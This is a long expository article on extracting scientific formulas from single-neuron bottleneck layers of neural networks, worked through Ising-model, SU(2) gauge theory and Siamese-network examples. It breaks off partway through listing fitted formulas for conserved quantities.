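# Reading scientific quantities from the bottleneck layers of neural networks

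## What a bottleneck is and how a formula is read from it

A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples until the function predicts well. Such a network may predict a physical system very well without helping a physicist understand it, because the adjustable numbers have no individual meaning. One solution is to give the network a bottleneck, which is a layer of one or a few neurons through which all the information used for the task must pass. Researchers train the network on scientific data, treat the bottleneck's output as a measured quantity, and look for a simple function of the inputs that reproduces it. They hope to find an order parameter (a quantity that is zero in one phase of matter and non-zero in another), a conserved quantity such as energy, or a force law. Wetzel and Scherzer (2017) applied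 this method to simulated magnets in *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, and later researchers applied it to planetary motion, electromagnetism and quantum simulators.

### Networks, losses and classifiers

A network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a row of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. A layer therefore turns a list of numbers a into σ(Wa + b), where W holds the weights, b holds the biases, and σ is the activation function. The first layer receives the input x, such as the position and velocity of a planet, and the last layer produces the prediction. The activation functions let a large enough network approximate any continuous function, rather than only weighted sums of its inputs.

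Training starts from random weights. A loss function combines the network's errors on the training examples into one number. For every weight, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The random starting point depends on a number called the seed, and two runs with different seeds usually end with quite different weights even if their predictions agree. Researchers set aside some examples, called held-out or test data, to check whether the network has learned a rule or only memorised its training examples.

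Many of the networks in this field are two-class classifiers, which give a probability as the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a sample is magnetised. The last step of a classifier is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number z to the range from 0 to 1. The input z is called the latent prediction. A latent prediction of 0 gives a probability of one half, 5 gives 0.993 and 10 gives 0.99995. The inputs with probability exactly one half form the decision boundary. Far from this boundary, the probability hardly changes while the latent prediction still varies considerably. This is one reason to remove the sigmoid before trying to read the network, as Wetzel (2024) recommends in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*. The usual loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that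 the network gave to the correct class, averaged over the examples. A network that always gives a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.6931, which Wetzel and Scherzer used as the baseline for their networks.

An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its own input, so it needs no yes-or-no labels. One half of the network, the encoder, compresses the input into a few numbers, and the other half, the decoder, rebuilds the input from them. Because the middle is narrower than the input, the network can't simply copy the input and has to keep only what the reconstruction needs. *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence* (2025) counts autoencoders among the most widely used architectures for interpretable machine learning on quantum data.

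### From many neurons to one, and the distortion

If an ordinary classifier learns to compute a planet's energy, we shouldn't expect to find the energy in a single neuron. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so the next layer can use the energy just as well when it is spread across forty neurons, and nothing in training favors putting it in one. Wetzel, Melko and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks*, describe such a quantity as "distributed among many neurons". Quantities also spread across neurons, on a smaller scale, in narrow layers that are wider than necessary. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations* (2026) reports on networks given observations of a pendulum, whose state takes two numbers to describe. A layer of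 eight neurons contained the pendulum's angle, but a plot of the layer's two main directions of variation showed no simple separation by angle.

A bottleneck of one neuron removes this freedom. Whatever comes after it sees a single number for each input, so if the network still does its task well, that number must hold what the task requires. Call it the bottleneck output, f(x). Call the scientifically meaningful quantity g(x), the underlying quantity. Wetzel gives an exact sense to the statement that the neuron has learned g: one can reconstruct g from f, and one can reconstruct f from g. Both hold when there is an invertible function φ, the distortion, such that

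f(x) = φ(g(x)).

The distortion makes it hard to read a formula for g, because researchers can observe only f, and any formula they fit to f describes φ and g together. Even when g has a short formula, φ is usually an arbitrary curve without one.

This curve arises because the layers after the bottleneck can undo almost any smooth re-encoding, so energy, twice the energy and the cube of the energy all work equally well. The bottleneck is like a thermometer with no degree marks, whose column rises with the temperature, though perhaps unevenly. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022), a textbook, describes an autoencoder for the Ising model (a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down) whose compressed number followed the magnetisation of the grid. It adds that one could still speak of a learned magnetisation if the relation between the two were S-shaped, as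 long as each value of one went with exactly one value of the other.

### The recipe

The general procedure below most closely follows the 2020 paper by Wetzel and colleagues, but the steps come in much the same order in other papers.

1. Choose a task that a network can solve well only by computing the quantity. For example, give the network two snapshots of a planet, each with a position and a velocity, and ask whether both belong to the same orbit. Positions and velocities change all the time, so the useful things to compare are quantities that stay constant along an orbit.
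2. Train the network with a bottleneck and confirm that it performs well. At chance level there is nothing in the bottleneck worth reading. Additional neurons can improve the accuracy, but they make the interpretation harder.
3. Feed in many inputs and record f(x) for each.
4. Fit a function of the inputs to these values. In polynomial regression the function is a weighted sum of products of the inputs, up to a chosen degree, and one raises the degree until the fit becomes good. Four inputs give 15 terms at degree 2 and 70 at degree 4, which is manageable. A grid of 28 by 28 magnets already gives more than 300,000 terms at degree 2, so large inputs call for some other way of narrowing the choice.
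5. Drop the terms with small coefficients, on the assumption that they are errors of approximation. This is a judgement, and a fair one only if the inputs have similar scales.
6. Check the formula on held-out data. Where the result is unclear, fit a higher degree and see whether the same terms dominate, or retrain the whole network from a new random seed and see which terms keep their ratio to one another. The overall scale and the constant may well change between runs, since they belong to φ.

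The fourth step works best when the recorded outputs cover a small enough range for φ to be nearly a straight line. Then f is roughly a constant plus a multiple of g, so a polynomial fit recovers g up to that constant and multiple.

### A toy fit

Suppose a network receives two inputs, a voltage x and a current y, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and has learned the electrical power g = xy. Its bottleneck outputs a distorted version of the power, f = φ(g) = 3 + 10g + 5g³, which equals 3 + 10xy + 5(xy)³. The researcher knows only the values of x, y and f.

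The R² score measures how well a formula fits the data. It is 1 minus the ratio of the fit's summed squared errors to the data's summed squared deviations from their mean. A perfect fit scores 1, a fit no better than the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. In the toy, the best polynomial of degree 1 scores 0. Degree 2 scores 0.990, with the formula f ≈ 3 + 11.8xy, and degree 3 adds nothing. Degree 4 scores 0.999, and degree 6 scores exactly 1. The jump at degree 2 comes from the product xy, and the small gains afterwards come from the bend in φ. So the researcher should stop at degree 2, discard the 3 and the 11.8, and keep xy.

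This would not work with a stronger distortion. With f = (xy)³, the scores are 0.71 at degree 2, 0.97 at degree 4 and 1 at degree 6. Someone who raised the degree until the fit was perfect would report x³y³, which is a correct formula for the output but is the cube of the electrical power, xy.

Symbolic regression does not fix the form of the function in advance. It searches over formulas, usually with an evolutionary algorithm. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes the widely used program PySR, which keeps populations of formulas, picks out good ones through small tournaments, and changes them by altering one part (mutation) or by swapping parts between two formulas (crossover). By default PySR measures complexity by counting nodes: every variable, constant and operation in a formula counts as one. The search returns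 the most accurate formula that it found at each level of complexity, and this list is the Pareto front. For the toy, a search with only addition and multiplication would return, among others:

| Nodes | Formula | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 11.8xy | 0.41 |
| 7 | 3 + 11.8xy | 0.990 |
| 17 | 3 + xy(10 + 5xyxy) | 1 |

All of these formulas are optimal in the sense of the search, and *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) points out that this leaves the choice of a single formula unclear. In Cranmer's view, the most useful equation in science balances accuracy against simplicity and is often not the most accurate one. A bottleneck adds another reason not to pick the most accurate formula. The formula with 17 nodes describes f perfectly, including its distortion, so it is a worse guide to g than the formula with seven.

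### Checking a known quantity and finding an unknown one

A researcher who already suspects that the network has learned the power can skip most of this work and just plot f against xy. In the toy example, all the points fall on one rising curve. The curve's exact shape doesn't matter, because any invertible φ will do, so the researcher doesn't have to work out the distortion. If f were plotted against x + y instead, the points would scatter.

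Such a check is stronger evidence at the bottleneck than elsewhere in a network. A common way to test whether a network encodes a quantity is to train a probe, a small second model that predicts the quantity from the network's internal values. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, warn that a successful probe does not prove that the network uses the quantity. With a single-neuron bottleneck, the whole prediction depends on f, so the network uses any quantity that matches f one-to-one. A loose correlation is much weaker evidence, because two physical quantities often rise and fall together in the same data.

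Finding an unknown quantity is harder than checking for a known one because there is no candidate to plot f against. The researcher has to get a formula from f by fitting, which φ complicates and which relies on a library of terms that someone had to choose. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) call checking for a known quantity verifying and finding an unknown one discovering, and they consider discovery usually very difficult without an initial idea. Published demonstrations can make the two hard to distinguish. When physicists recover a textbook law by regression, they follow the procedure for discovery, but they already know the answer, so they know which degree to stop at and which small terms to distrust. Gambhir and colleagues say explainable machine learning has "not yet" explained anything new in high-energy physics.

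### What counts as an interpretation

The two reviews define interpretability differently. For Wetzel and colleagues, interpreting a model means translating the concepts it has learned into a language that humans can understand. They add that someone may do this without coming to understand the phenomenon behind the data. Gambhir and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explainability. Interpretability concerns a model's structure, and whether a person can follow, or at least approximate, how it gets from input to output. Explainability concerns the model's scientific content and requires a link to existing knowledge of the field. For example, the standard formulas for the density of dark matter haloes, the invisible clumps of matter around galaxies, are interpretable because it is clear what each parameter does, but nobody can fully explain why the haloes have that shape.

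An example from Gambhir and colleagues applies directly to bottlenecks. Suppose a symbolic search on gravitational data returns Newton's potential with an additional term, α/r³. A physicist of Newton's time could blame the search's measure of simplicity, lose trust in the model, or conclude that Newtonian gravity is incomplete. Gambhir and colleagues want researchers to decide beforehand how they would respond to such a result, much as experimenters blind their analyses, because afterwards it is too easy to accept an expected formula and explain away an unexpected one.

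Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, object to treating a short formula as an understood one. All sixteen works they classified equated interpretability with brevity, and only two also required a physical mechanism. Their counterexample is a formula for a bending beam, u = λ₁F − λ₂F², where F is the force at the end of the beam and u is the displacement. An engineer recognises an elastic response in the first term and a stiffening effect in the second. If F is instead the hours a student spends on revision and u is the exam result relative to the average, the formula is just as short, but nobody can say what its terms stand for. The engineer's understanding came from prior knowledge of beams, not from the fit. Rowan and Doostan therefore call a learned model interpretable only if it can be derived from basic physical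 principles, or if it is an empirical part of a model that can be. They accept that, under this definition, a truly new principle would not be interpretable when it was discovered.

This is a sound objection to the word "interpretable", but a weaker one to the method. Rowan and Doostan grant that a short formula makes a later derivation possible, which a page of network weights hardly does. Kepler published his third law of planetary motion in 1619 without knowing why it held, and Newton derived it some seventy years later. Gambhir and colleagues would call the law interpretable from the start and explainable once Newton derived it, while Rowan and Doostan would call it interpretable only after the derivation. They would hardly disagree about what Kepler had found. A new formula from a bottleneck would be like Kepler's law in 1619, except that its discoverers would also have to ask whether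 some of it is only φ, a doubt Kepler did not have.

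## Order parameters of the Ising model and of a gauge theory

Wetzel and Scherzer tried the method on two systems whose order parameters physicists already knew, so they could compare the formulas from their networks with the textbook ones. The simpler system is the Ising model, a square grid of spins, each of which points up (s = +1) or down (s = −1). A configuration x is one complete pattern of ups and downs, and its energy is

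E(x) = −Σ sᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring spins. Two neighbours that point the same way lower the energy by 1, and two that point opposite ways raise it by 1. At low temperature most spins therefore align, and the magnetisation m, which is the average of all the spins, is close to +1 or −1. This is the ordered phase. At high temperature heat scrambles the spins and m is close to 0. On a very large grid the ordered phase gives way to the disordered one at a temperature of 2/ln(1 + √2) ≈ 2.27, in units where the coupling between neighbours has strength 1.

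The order parameter is |m|, the absolute value of the magnetisation. The energy also marks the transition, because it changes most steeply there. But it isn't an order parameter, because neighbouring spins are aligned more often than not in both phases.

Wetzel and Scherzer simulated 55,000 configurations of a 28 × 28 grid, spread evenly over eleven temperatures between 0 and 5. They trained a classifier to distinguish configurations below T = 1.6 from those above T = 2.9, leaving out the temperatures in between. Ordinary networks could already do this. In *Machine learning phases of matter* (2016), Carrasquilla and Melko had also shown that the hidden neurons of a small classifier follow the magnetisation, m. They checked for this known quantity by plotting the neurons against m, whereas Wetzel and Scherzer wanted to get the formula from the network's structure.

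### The correlation probing network

Their design, the correlation probing network, has three parts. A local network turns a small patch of the grid into one number, and applies the same function h to every patch. An averaging layer takes the mean of these numbers over all patches. A prediction network then turns the mean into a probability. The averaging layer is the bottleneck, and its output is

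f(x) = average of h(patch) over all patches of x.

One number per patch was enough for both of their systems. They suggest that the Heisenberg model, whose spins can point in any direction in space, might need three.

Averaging discards all information about where on the grid something happened. This is harmless in a uniform magnet, where every site is equivalent, but it is an assumption about the physics that other magnets can violate. Morishita and Todo (2021), in *Randomized-gauge test for machine learning of Ising model order parameter*, constructed such a magnet by multiplying each spin by a random sign, which differed from site to site but stayed the same in all samples, and changing the couplings to match. The new magnet has the same phases at the same temperatures, but its configurations look random even at low temperature. A fully connected network still worked, because it has a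 separate weight for every spin and could absorb the signs into the weights. A correlation probing network would fail because it treats all spins alike, so the random signs would cancel in the average.

### Shrinking the receptive field

The patch size is the receptive field of the local network. Wetzel and Scherzer began with a patch as large as the whole grid, then retrained the network from scratch with smaller and smaller patches and compared the losses. While the loss stays low, the patch still contains enough information for the classification, and a jump in the loss means that the last reduction removed some of that information.

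| Receptive field | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 0.0006 | 0.0232 |
| 1 × 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00000012 |
| 1 × 1 | 0.2015 | 0.1886 |
| Random guessing | 0.6931 | 0.6931 |

A loss of 0.1886 means that the network typically gives the correct phase a probability of about 83%. The 28 × 28 network typically gives it about 98%, and the 1 × 2 network nearly 100%.

The network with the largest patch does worse than the one with a patch of two spins, even though it could compute everything the smaller one computes. Its validation loss is almost forty times its training loss, which is usually a sign of overfitting. Its single patch covers the whole grid, so the averaging layer has nothing to average and the network has plenty of freedom to memorise. Reducing the patch to two neighbouring spins removed that freedom without losing anything useful. Reducing it further to one spin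 lost some useful information, although the network still did much better than guessing.

### From one spin to the magnetisation

With a 1 × 1 patch, the local network receives one spin at a time, so the bottleneck output is f(x) = (1/N) Σ h(sᵢ), where N is the number of spins. Wetzel and Scherzer expand h in powers of s:

h(s) = h₀ + h₁s + h₂s² + h₃s³ + …

Because s is +1 or −1, s² is always 1. It follows that s³ is just s, s⁴ is 1 again, and so on. Every even power is a constant and every odd power is s, so the whole series collapses to h(s) = A + Bs, with A = h₀ + h₂ + … and B = h₁ + h₃ + …. Averaging over the grid gives

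f(x) = A + Bm.

This is exact, however many layers the local network has. Any function with only two possible inputs is linear on those inputs, because a straight line goes through any two points. The bottleneck output must therefore be the magnetisation, up to a scale factor and an additive constant, and the distortion φ is a straight line by construction.

A grid with all spins up and a grid with all spins down are both ordered, but they lie at opposite ends of the range of m. The layers after the bottleneck therefore take the absolute value of m. When Wetzel and Scherzer plotted the latent prediction against |m|, the points fell on a line, so the latent prediction is approximately w|m| + b for some weight w and constant b.

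### From two spins to the energy

A patch of two neighbours allows one more term. By the same reasoning, any function of two spins reduces to

h(s, s′) = A + Bs + B′s′ + Css′,

and averaging it over the grid gives

f(x) = A + (B + B′)m + Ce,

where e is the average product of neighbouring spins. The algebra leaves two candidates, m and e, in an unknown mixture. (Wetzel and Scherzer's version of the expansion contains a small error, which Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026), in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, correct while extending it to patches of any shape.)

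Wetzel and Scherzer used the losses to choose between the two. The 1 × 1 network already had access to m and its loss was far higher, so the 1 × 2 network's improvement had to come from e. A plot supported this conclusion, as the latent prediction of the 1 × 2 network followed e closely and showed no such relation with |m|. Since E(x) is minus the sum of the products over all neighbouring pairs, e is minus the energy divided by the number of pairs.

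Two steps here require judgement. In the slides *Interpreting Neural Networks in the Context of Physical Phase Diagrams*, Wetzel points out that the network computes only half of the energy, because the 1 × 2 patch contains only neighbours along one direction of the grid. The physicist supplies the other half, knowing that the two directions are equivalent. Wetzel also mentions that the 1 × 2 network can learn the magnetisation instead, and that training finds this solution more easily. Someone who trained the network once and stopped at that solution would have read off a different formula from the same architecture, with the loss as the only sign of a problem.

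### Why the energy is enough

There is a general reason why the energy classifies so well. In thermal equilibrium at temperature T, the configuration x occurs with probability

P(x | T) = e^(−E(x)/T) / Z(T),

where Z(T) is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. The configuration enters this formula only through its energy. Two configurations with the same energy are equally likely at every temperature, however different they look, so no other property of them can improve a guess of the temperature. Basu, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning of Ising criticality with spin-shuffling*, write this as P(T | x) = P(T | E(x)) and apply it to any classes that depend on temperature, such as the two phases.

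Arnold and Schäfer (2022), in *Replacing neural networks by optimal analytical predictors*, derive the best possible classifier explicitly. It gives the cold class the probability

P_cold(x) / (P_cold(x) + P_hot(x)),

where P_cold(x) is the sum of P(x | T) over the cold training temperatures and P_hot(x) is the sum over the hot ones. Its predictions do not change at all if one replaces the configuration by its energy. In the simplest case, with one cold temperature T₁ and one hot temperature T₂, the latent prediction of this classifier is

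ln(P_cold/P_hot) = −(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)E(x) + ln(Z(T₂)/Z(T₁)),

which is a straight line in the energy. With several temperatures on each side the line bends, but it still falls steadily as the energy rises, so each latent prediction corresponds to exactly one energy. Wetzel and Scherzer expect a straight line for a different reason, namely that near the decision boundary the latent prediction and the quantity have parallel gradients.

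A classifier of thermal samples therefore does not need the order parameter, and the magnetisation can at best match the energy. Networks trained to predict temperature show how much worse it can do. In *Phase transition encoded in neural network*, Kashiwa, Kikuchi and Tomiya (2018) trained networks to pick the temperature of a 16 × 16 configuration from twenty options. The best possible accuracy was 40.1%, because the same energy can occur at several temperatures. A fully connected network reached 16.8%, and its hidden neurons followed the magnetisation. A convolutional network, which scans the grid in patches, reached 35.9%, and its neurons followed the energy. In Morishita and Todo's version, with a 64 × 64 grid and nine mostly high temperatures, the corresponding accuracies were 21.3% and 95.7%. The accuracies differ in both cases because the energy changes with temperature everywhere,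 whereas the magnetisation is nearly constant except around the transition.

### Why the magnetisation did so badly

That explanation doesn't quite fit Wetzel and Scherzer's own result, because a loss of 0.19 is far too high for such an easy task. Their network only had to distinguish cold from hot at temperatures well away from the transition, and for this the magnetisation should be almost as good as the energy. In equilibrium |m| is about 0.99 at T = 1.5, and at T = 3 it should be around 0.1 on a grid of this size. Basu and colleagues trained a classifier on the magnetisation alone, for a 40 × 40 grid, and it was 100% accurate outside the critical region.

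The simulation is the likely cause. Wetzel and Scherzer used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which usually changes one spin at a time. *Parameter diagnostics of phases and phase transition learning by neural networks* (Suchsland and Wessel, 2018) describes how the grid can then split at low temperature into two large regions, one with spins up and one with spins down. The split lasts a long time because one-spin changes move the boundary slowly, and it leaves the magnetisation close to zero despite the low temperature. Wetzel and Scherzer lowered the temperature gradually (simulated annealing), which makes such states rarer but does not rule them out.

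The energy can distinguish a hot sample from an ordered one with zero magnetisation. If the left half of a 28 × 28 grid points up and the right half points down, with the edges joined so that each row forms a ring, then m = 0, as in an ideal hot sample. But only two of the 28 neighbouring pairs in each row disagree, so the average product of horizontal neighbours is 24/28 ≈ 0.86, compared with about 0.41 in a hot sample at T = 3. The 1 × 2 network can separate the two samples easily, but the 1 × 1 network can't separate them at all. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) also warns that a classifier that ignores energy may misclassify ordered samples with unusually low magnetisation.

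Suchsland and Wessel saw the effect directly. A network that had trained only on well-mixed samples, and used the magnetisation, misclassified all the split samples. After training on data that included them, the hidden neurons no longer clearly followed the magnetisation and showed traces of a linear relation with the energy. So the large gap between 1 × 1 and 1 × 2 in Wetzel and Scherzer's table probably reflects trapped simulations more than the relative merits of magnetisation and energy in a real magnet.

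### What a formula for the energy is worth

A network that learns the energy is only partly useful for finding the order parameter of an unknown material, because the energy's formula depends on the couplings of one particular magnet, while the magnetisation keeps its meaning when the couplings change. Basu and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on the ordinary Ising model and then testing them on one in which nearly all the coupling is between diagonal neighbours. Near the transition, the classifier that used only the magnetisation was right 84.8% of the time. Adding the energy to its inputs reduced this to 72.8%.

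Reliance on energy also makes the estimated transition temperature harder to trust. Wetzel and Scherzer estimated it as the temperature where the average predicted probability is one half, and obtained 2.5 ± 0.5 with the 1 × 1 network and 2.25 ± 0.25 with the 1 × 2 network. Both agree with the exact 2.27, but the test was coarse because the simulated temperatures were 0.5 apart. For a classifier that relies on energy, the halfway point depends on the training temperatures. With one cold and one hot training temperature, it lies where the energy equals its average over all inverse temperatures between the two. According to the exact solution of the Ising model, this is at about 2.18 for training at T = 1.5 and T = 3, and at about 1.95 for training at T = 1 and T = 3. Such a classifier would have a halfway point even in a system with no phase transition. Arnold and Schäfer instead look for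 the temperature at which the average prediction changes fastest, which has a more direct connection to a change in the system.

### SU(2) lattice gauge theory

The second system is SU(2) gauge theory, a simplified theory of the strong force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. Under ordinary conditions quarks are confined, meaning that nobody finds one on its own. At extremely high temperatures they come free. The theory reproduces this phase change with the force field alone, without quarks.

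To simulate it, physicists replace space and time by a grid in four dimensions. Wetzel and Scherzer's grid has 2 steps in time and 8 in each direction of space, and all four directions wrap around. The variables sit on the links between neighbouring points. Each link carries a 2 × 2 matrix U, which four real numbers determine:

U = a·1 + i(bσ₁ + cσ₂ + dσ₃), with a² + b² + c² + d² = 1.

Here 1 is the identity matrix and the σ's are three fixed matrices (the Pauli matrices). Every point has one link in each of the four directions, so a sample consists of 1,024 points with 16 numbers each. A coupling β corresponds to the inverse temperature in the Ising model. The theory confines quarks at small β but not at large β.

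The order parameter is harder to guess than a magnetisation, because a single link matrix U has no physical meaning. A gauge transformation assigns an arbitrary matrix Ω of the same kind to every grid point and replaces each U by Ω U Ω′⁻¹, where Ω belongs to the start of the link and Ω′ to its end. This changes no measurable quantity, so measurable quantities can be built from the link matrices only along closed paths, which return to their starting point. When the matrices along such a path are multiplied, the Ω's in the middle cancel, and the trace of the product (the sum of its diagonal entries) stays the same.

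The Polyakov loop is the closed path that runs straight through time until time wraps around. With two time steps it consists of just two links, with matrices U₀ and U₁, and its value is

L = tr(U₀U₁) = 2(a₀a₁ − b₀b₁ − c₀c₁ − d₀d₁).

The spatial average of L is zero in the confined phase and non-zero in the deconfined phase. Like the magnetisation, it can have either sign. Multiplying all the time links of one time step by −1 changes the sign of every loop and leaves the probability of the sample the same, just as flipping all the spins of an Ising magnet changes the sign of the magnetisation and leaves the probability the same.

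### Locating the patch

Wetzel and Scherzer simulated 15,600 samples at 26 values of β between 1 and 3.5. To proceed as if they didn't know about the transition, they started with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most and needs no labels. The results suggested a change somewhere between β = 1.8 and 2.2, although the components were not correlated with the Polyakov loop. They then trained the correlation probing network to distinguish samples at β = 1 to 1.2 from samples at β = 3.3 to 3.5.

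The loss stayed near zero as the patch shrank from the full 2 × 8 × 8 × 8 grid to 2 × 1 × 1 × 1, a single point in space at both time steps. Even with the prediction network reduced to its output neuron, the validation loss was only 4 × 10⁻⁷. With a patch of 1 × 1 × 1 × 1, the validation loss rose to 0.948, worse than random guessing. Such a patch contains only one of the two time links needed to close a loop.

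This test already narrows down what the network has learned. The small patch contains eight matrices, two in the time direction and six in the spatial directions. The six spatial matrices lead out of the patch and no path within it leads back, so a gauge transformation at their far ends can give them any value. The only closed path in the patch runs through time. Since the learned quantity must not change under gauge transformations, we can conclude before fitting any formula that it is some function of the Polyakov loop.

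The network could also have guessed β from a sum over small square loops. The probability of a sample in this theory depends on β in the same way as an Ising configuration's depends on 1/T, with this sum in place of the energy, so by the argument above the sum is all one needs for the best guess of β. However, a square loop doesn't fit into a 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 patch, and the Polyakov loop was sufficient for such widely separated values of β. The test therefore led to the order parameter here, whereas in the Ising model it led to the energy, because the order parameter fitted into the smallest patch but did not suffice for the simulated data.

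### The fit with 561 terms

Wetzel and Scherzer got the formula without the gauge argument. When the prediction network has no hidden layers, the latent prediction is a constant plus a multiple of an average over patches. They therefore cut every sample into its 512 patches and trained a new local network to classify single patches. This network makes many more mistakes, because one patch is much weaker evidence than a whole grid, but it has 512 times as many examples to learn from.

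A patch holds 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 numbers. A polynomial of degree 2 in 32 variables has 1 constant, 32 linear terms and 528 squares and products, which makes 561 terms. Wetzel and Scherzer fitted it to the latent predictions for 1% of the data, checked it on another 1%, and found that degree 2 did best among the degrees they tried. Four coefficients stood out:

| Term | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| a₀a₁ | +7.38 |
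| b₀b₁ | −7.23 |
| c₀c₁ | −7.30 |
| d₀d₁ | −7.46 |
| Next largest quoted (d₀c₁, a₁b₁) | −0.29, +0.25 |

All four belong to the time links. Dividing by their common size and dropping the rest gives a₀a₁ − b₀b₁ − c₀c₁ − d₀d₁, which is half the Polyakov loop.

Wetzel and Scherzer justify dropping 557 terms by estimating the error of the fit from the coefficients. If the four large coefficients, which range from 7.23 to 7.46, are really equal, then their spread of 0.24 measures that error. The next coefficients are about as large as the spread, so they could be errors too. This argument assumes that the four are equal, but gauge symmetry gives an independent reason to drop terms such as a₁b₁, which change under a gauge transformation and so can't belong to a physical quantity.

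They repeated the fit without training a new network on patches, by copying the weights of the full network into a local one and fitting the local network's output directly. The same four terms had the largest coefficients, between 26.6 and 27.9 in magnitude, and one again had the opposite sign to the other three. The largest other coefficient they quote was 2.5, so this fit was noisier, but both fits gave the same formula. When they plotted the latent prediction of the full correlation probing network against the Polyakov loop, the points again lay close to a line.

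### Simulations that kept one sign

The networks gave transition estimates of β = 1.99 ± 0.10 with the small patch and 1.97 ± 0.10 with the full grid. A direct calculation from the same samples gave 1.880 ± 0.025. The difference may not be meaningful, since it is about the size of the networks' quoted error and about one step between simulated values of β. Wetzel and Scherzer attribute it to how they started the simulations. They set every link matrix to the identity, which makes every Polyakov loop positive. At large β a simulation rarely crosses from positive to negative loops, so their samples did not cover both possibilities. They acknowledge that the simulations were "not fully ergodic", meaning that they did not visit all configurations with the right frequency, and that this would shift the estimated transition.

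The missing sign matters more for the formula than for the transition. If the simulations had visited both signs equally often, patches with loops L and −L would be equally common in each phase, and the best patch classifier would have to treat them alike. It could depend on L², but not on L. The coefficients of a₀a₁ and the other three products would then be zero in a perfect fit. The 561-term fit also does not include L², because L² is a polynomial of degree 4. The clean result in the table therefore depends on the bias in the samples.

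The second fit would probably still have worked, because it leaves the prediction network in place after the averaging. That network could remove the average loop's sign, as the 1 × 1 Ising network did with the magnetisation. The actual data had no sign to remove, and Wetzel and Scherzer found that a straight line, −0.71f + 9.85, described the whole prediction network, whereas the Ising network had needed an absolute value.

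## Conserved quantities from networks that compare two observations

The classifiers for the Ising magnet and the gauge theory had two classes each, and the physicists knew which class each sample belonged to. When the classes are defined by a conserved quantity such as a planet's energy, each orbit is its own class, and most future orbits will be missing from the training data. In their 2020 paper, Wetzel and colleagues made this a yes-or-no task by training a network to determine whether two observations came from the same orbit. They used a Siamese network, a design that dates from 1993, when engineers used it to verify signatures and fingerprints.

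### Two copies and one difference

A Siamese network consists of two copies of one network, which share all their weights throughout training. One copy receives the observation x and the other receives x′. In the version by Wetzel and colleagues each copy ends in a bottleneck of one neuron, so the pair shrinks to two numbers, f(x) and f(x′). The output of the whole network is

F = sigmoid(w(f(x) − f(x′))² + b),

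where w and b are the only adjustable numbers after the bottleneck. Related pairs carry the label 0 and unrelated pairs the label 1, so F is the probability that the two observations are unrelated. In a working network w is positive and b is negative. With w = 1 and b = −4, for example, two equal outputs give a probability of 0.02, a difference of 2 lies on the decision boundary, and a difference of 4 gives a probability of almost 1.

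If f changed along an orbit, some related pairs would have quite different outputs. The network could classify these pairs as related only by widening its tolerance, which would also let in more unrelated pairs. Training therefore favours an f that is constant along each orbit. f must also differ between orbits, because otherwise every pair would look alike and the loss could not fall below ln 2. A function with both properties is a conserved quantity. The same argument applies to two observers' measurements of one event, where the natural solution is a symmetry invariant, a quantity on which all observers agree.

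Even a perfect invariant leaves some classification errors, because two unrelated orbits can have nearly the same value. The comparison also does not remove the distortion φ, because equal values of g give equal values of φ(g) for any φ. It only makes the additive constant, sign and scale of φ irrelevant, since the constant cancels in the difference, squaring removes the sign, and w absorbs the scale. To get a formula by polynomial regression, Wetzel and colleagues still had to assume that the output is nearly linear in the invariant near the decision boundary.

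### Three invariants at degree 2

In special relativity, an event has a time and a place, (t, x, y, z), and observers in relative motion assign different numbers to the same event. A Lorentz transformation converts one observer's numbers into another's. In units where the speed of light is 1, an observer who moves along the x direction with speed β measures

t′ = γ(t − βx) and x′ = γ(x − βt), with γ = 1/√(1 − β²).

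At β = 0.6, γ is 1.25, and an event at t = 5 and x = 3 in one frame is at t′ = 4 and x′ = 0 in the other. Both observers agree on the spacetime interval, s² = −t² + x² + y² + z², which is −16.

Wetzel and colleagues drew 50,000 random events and applied a random Lorentz transformation to each to make 50,000 related pairs. They then shuffled the second members of these pairs to make 50,000 unrelated pairs, and tested the network on another 5,000 pairs of each kind.

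In the next task, a particle of mass 1 orbits in a plane around a fixed centre that attracts it as the sun attracts a planet. An observation consists of position and velocity, (x, y, v_x, v_y), and a related pair shows the same particle at two different times. The last task concerns electric and magnetic fields, E and B, whose six components also change from one observer to another under Lorentz transformations.

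| Task | Training pairs | Test accuracy | R², degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacetime events | 100,000 | 92% | 0.0005 | 0.9893 | 0.9899 | 0.9906 |
| Orbits | 100,000 | 97% | −0.0003 | 0.9939 | 0.9940 | 0.9858 |
| Fields | 400,000 | 94% | 0.0000 | 0.9902 | 0.9902 | 0.9946 |

The R² scores are for test data. In all three tasks the score is practically zero at degree 1, jumps at degree 2 and then hardly changes, so Wetzel and colleagues stopped at degree 2. The main terms of the fitted formulas were:

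- Spacetime events: f ≈ −87.41t² + 88.63x² + 88.61y² + 88.10z² − 60.48, or about 88s² − 60.
- Orbits: f ≈ −403.71xv_y + 402.44yv_x, or about −403 times the angular momentum, L = xv_y − yv_x.
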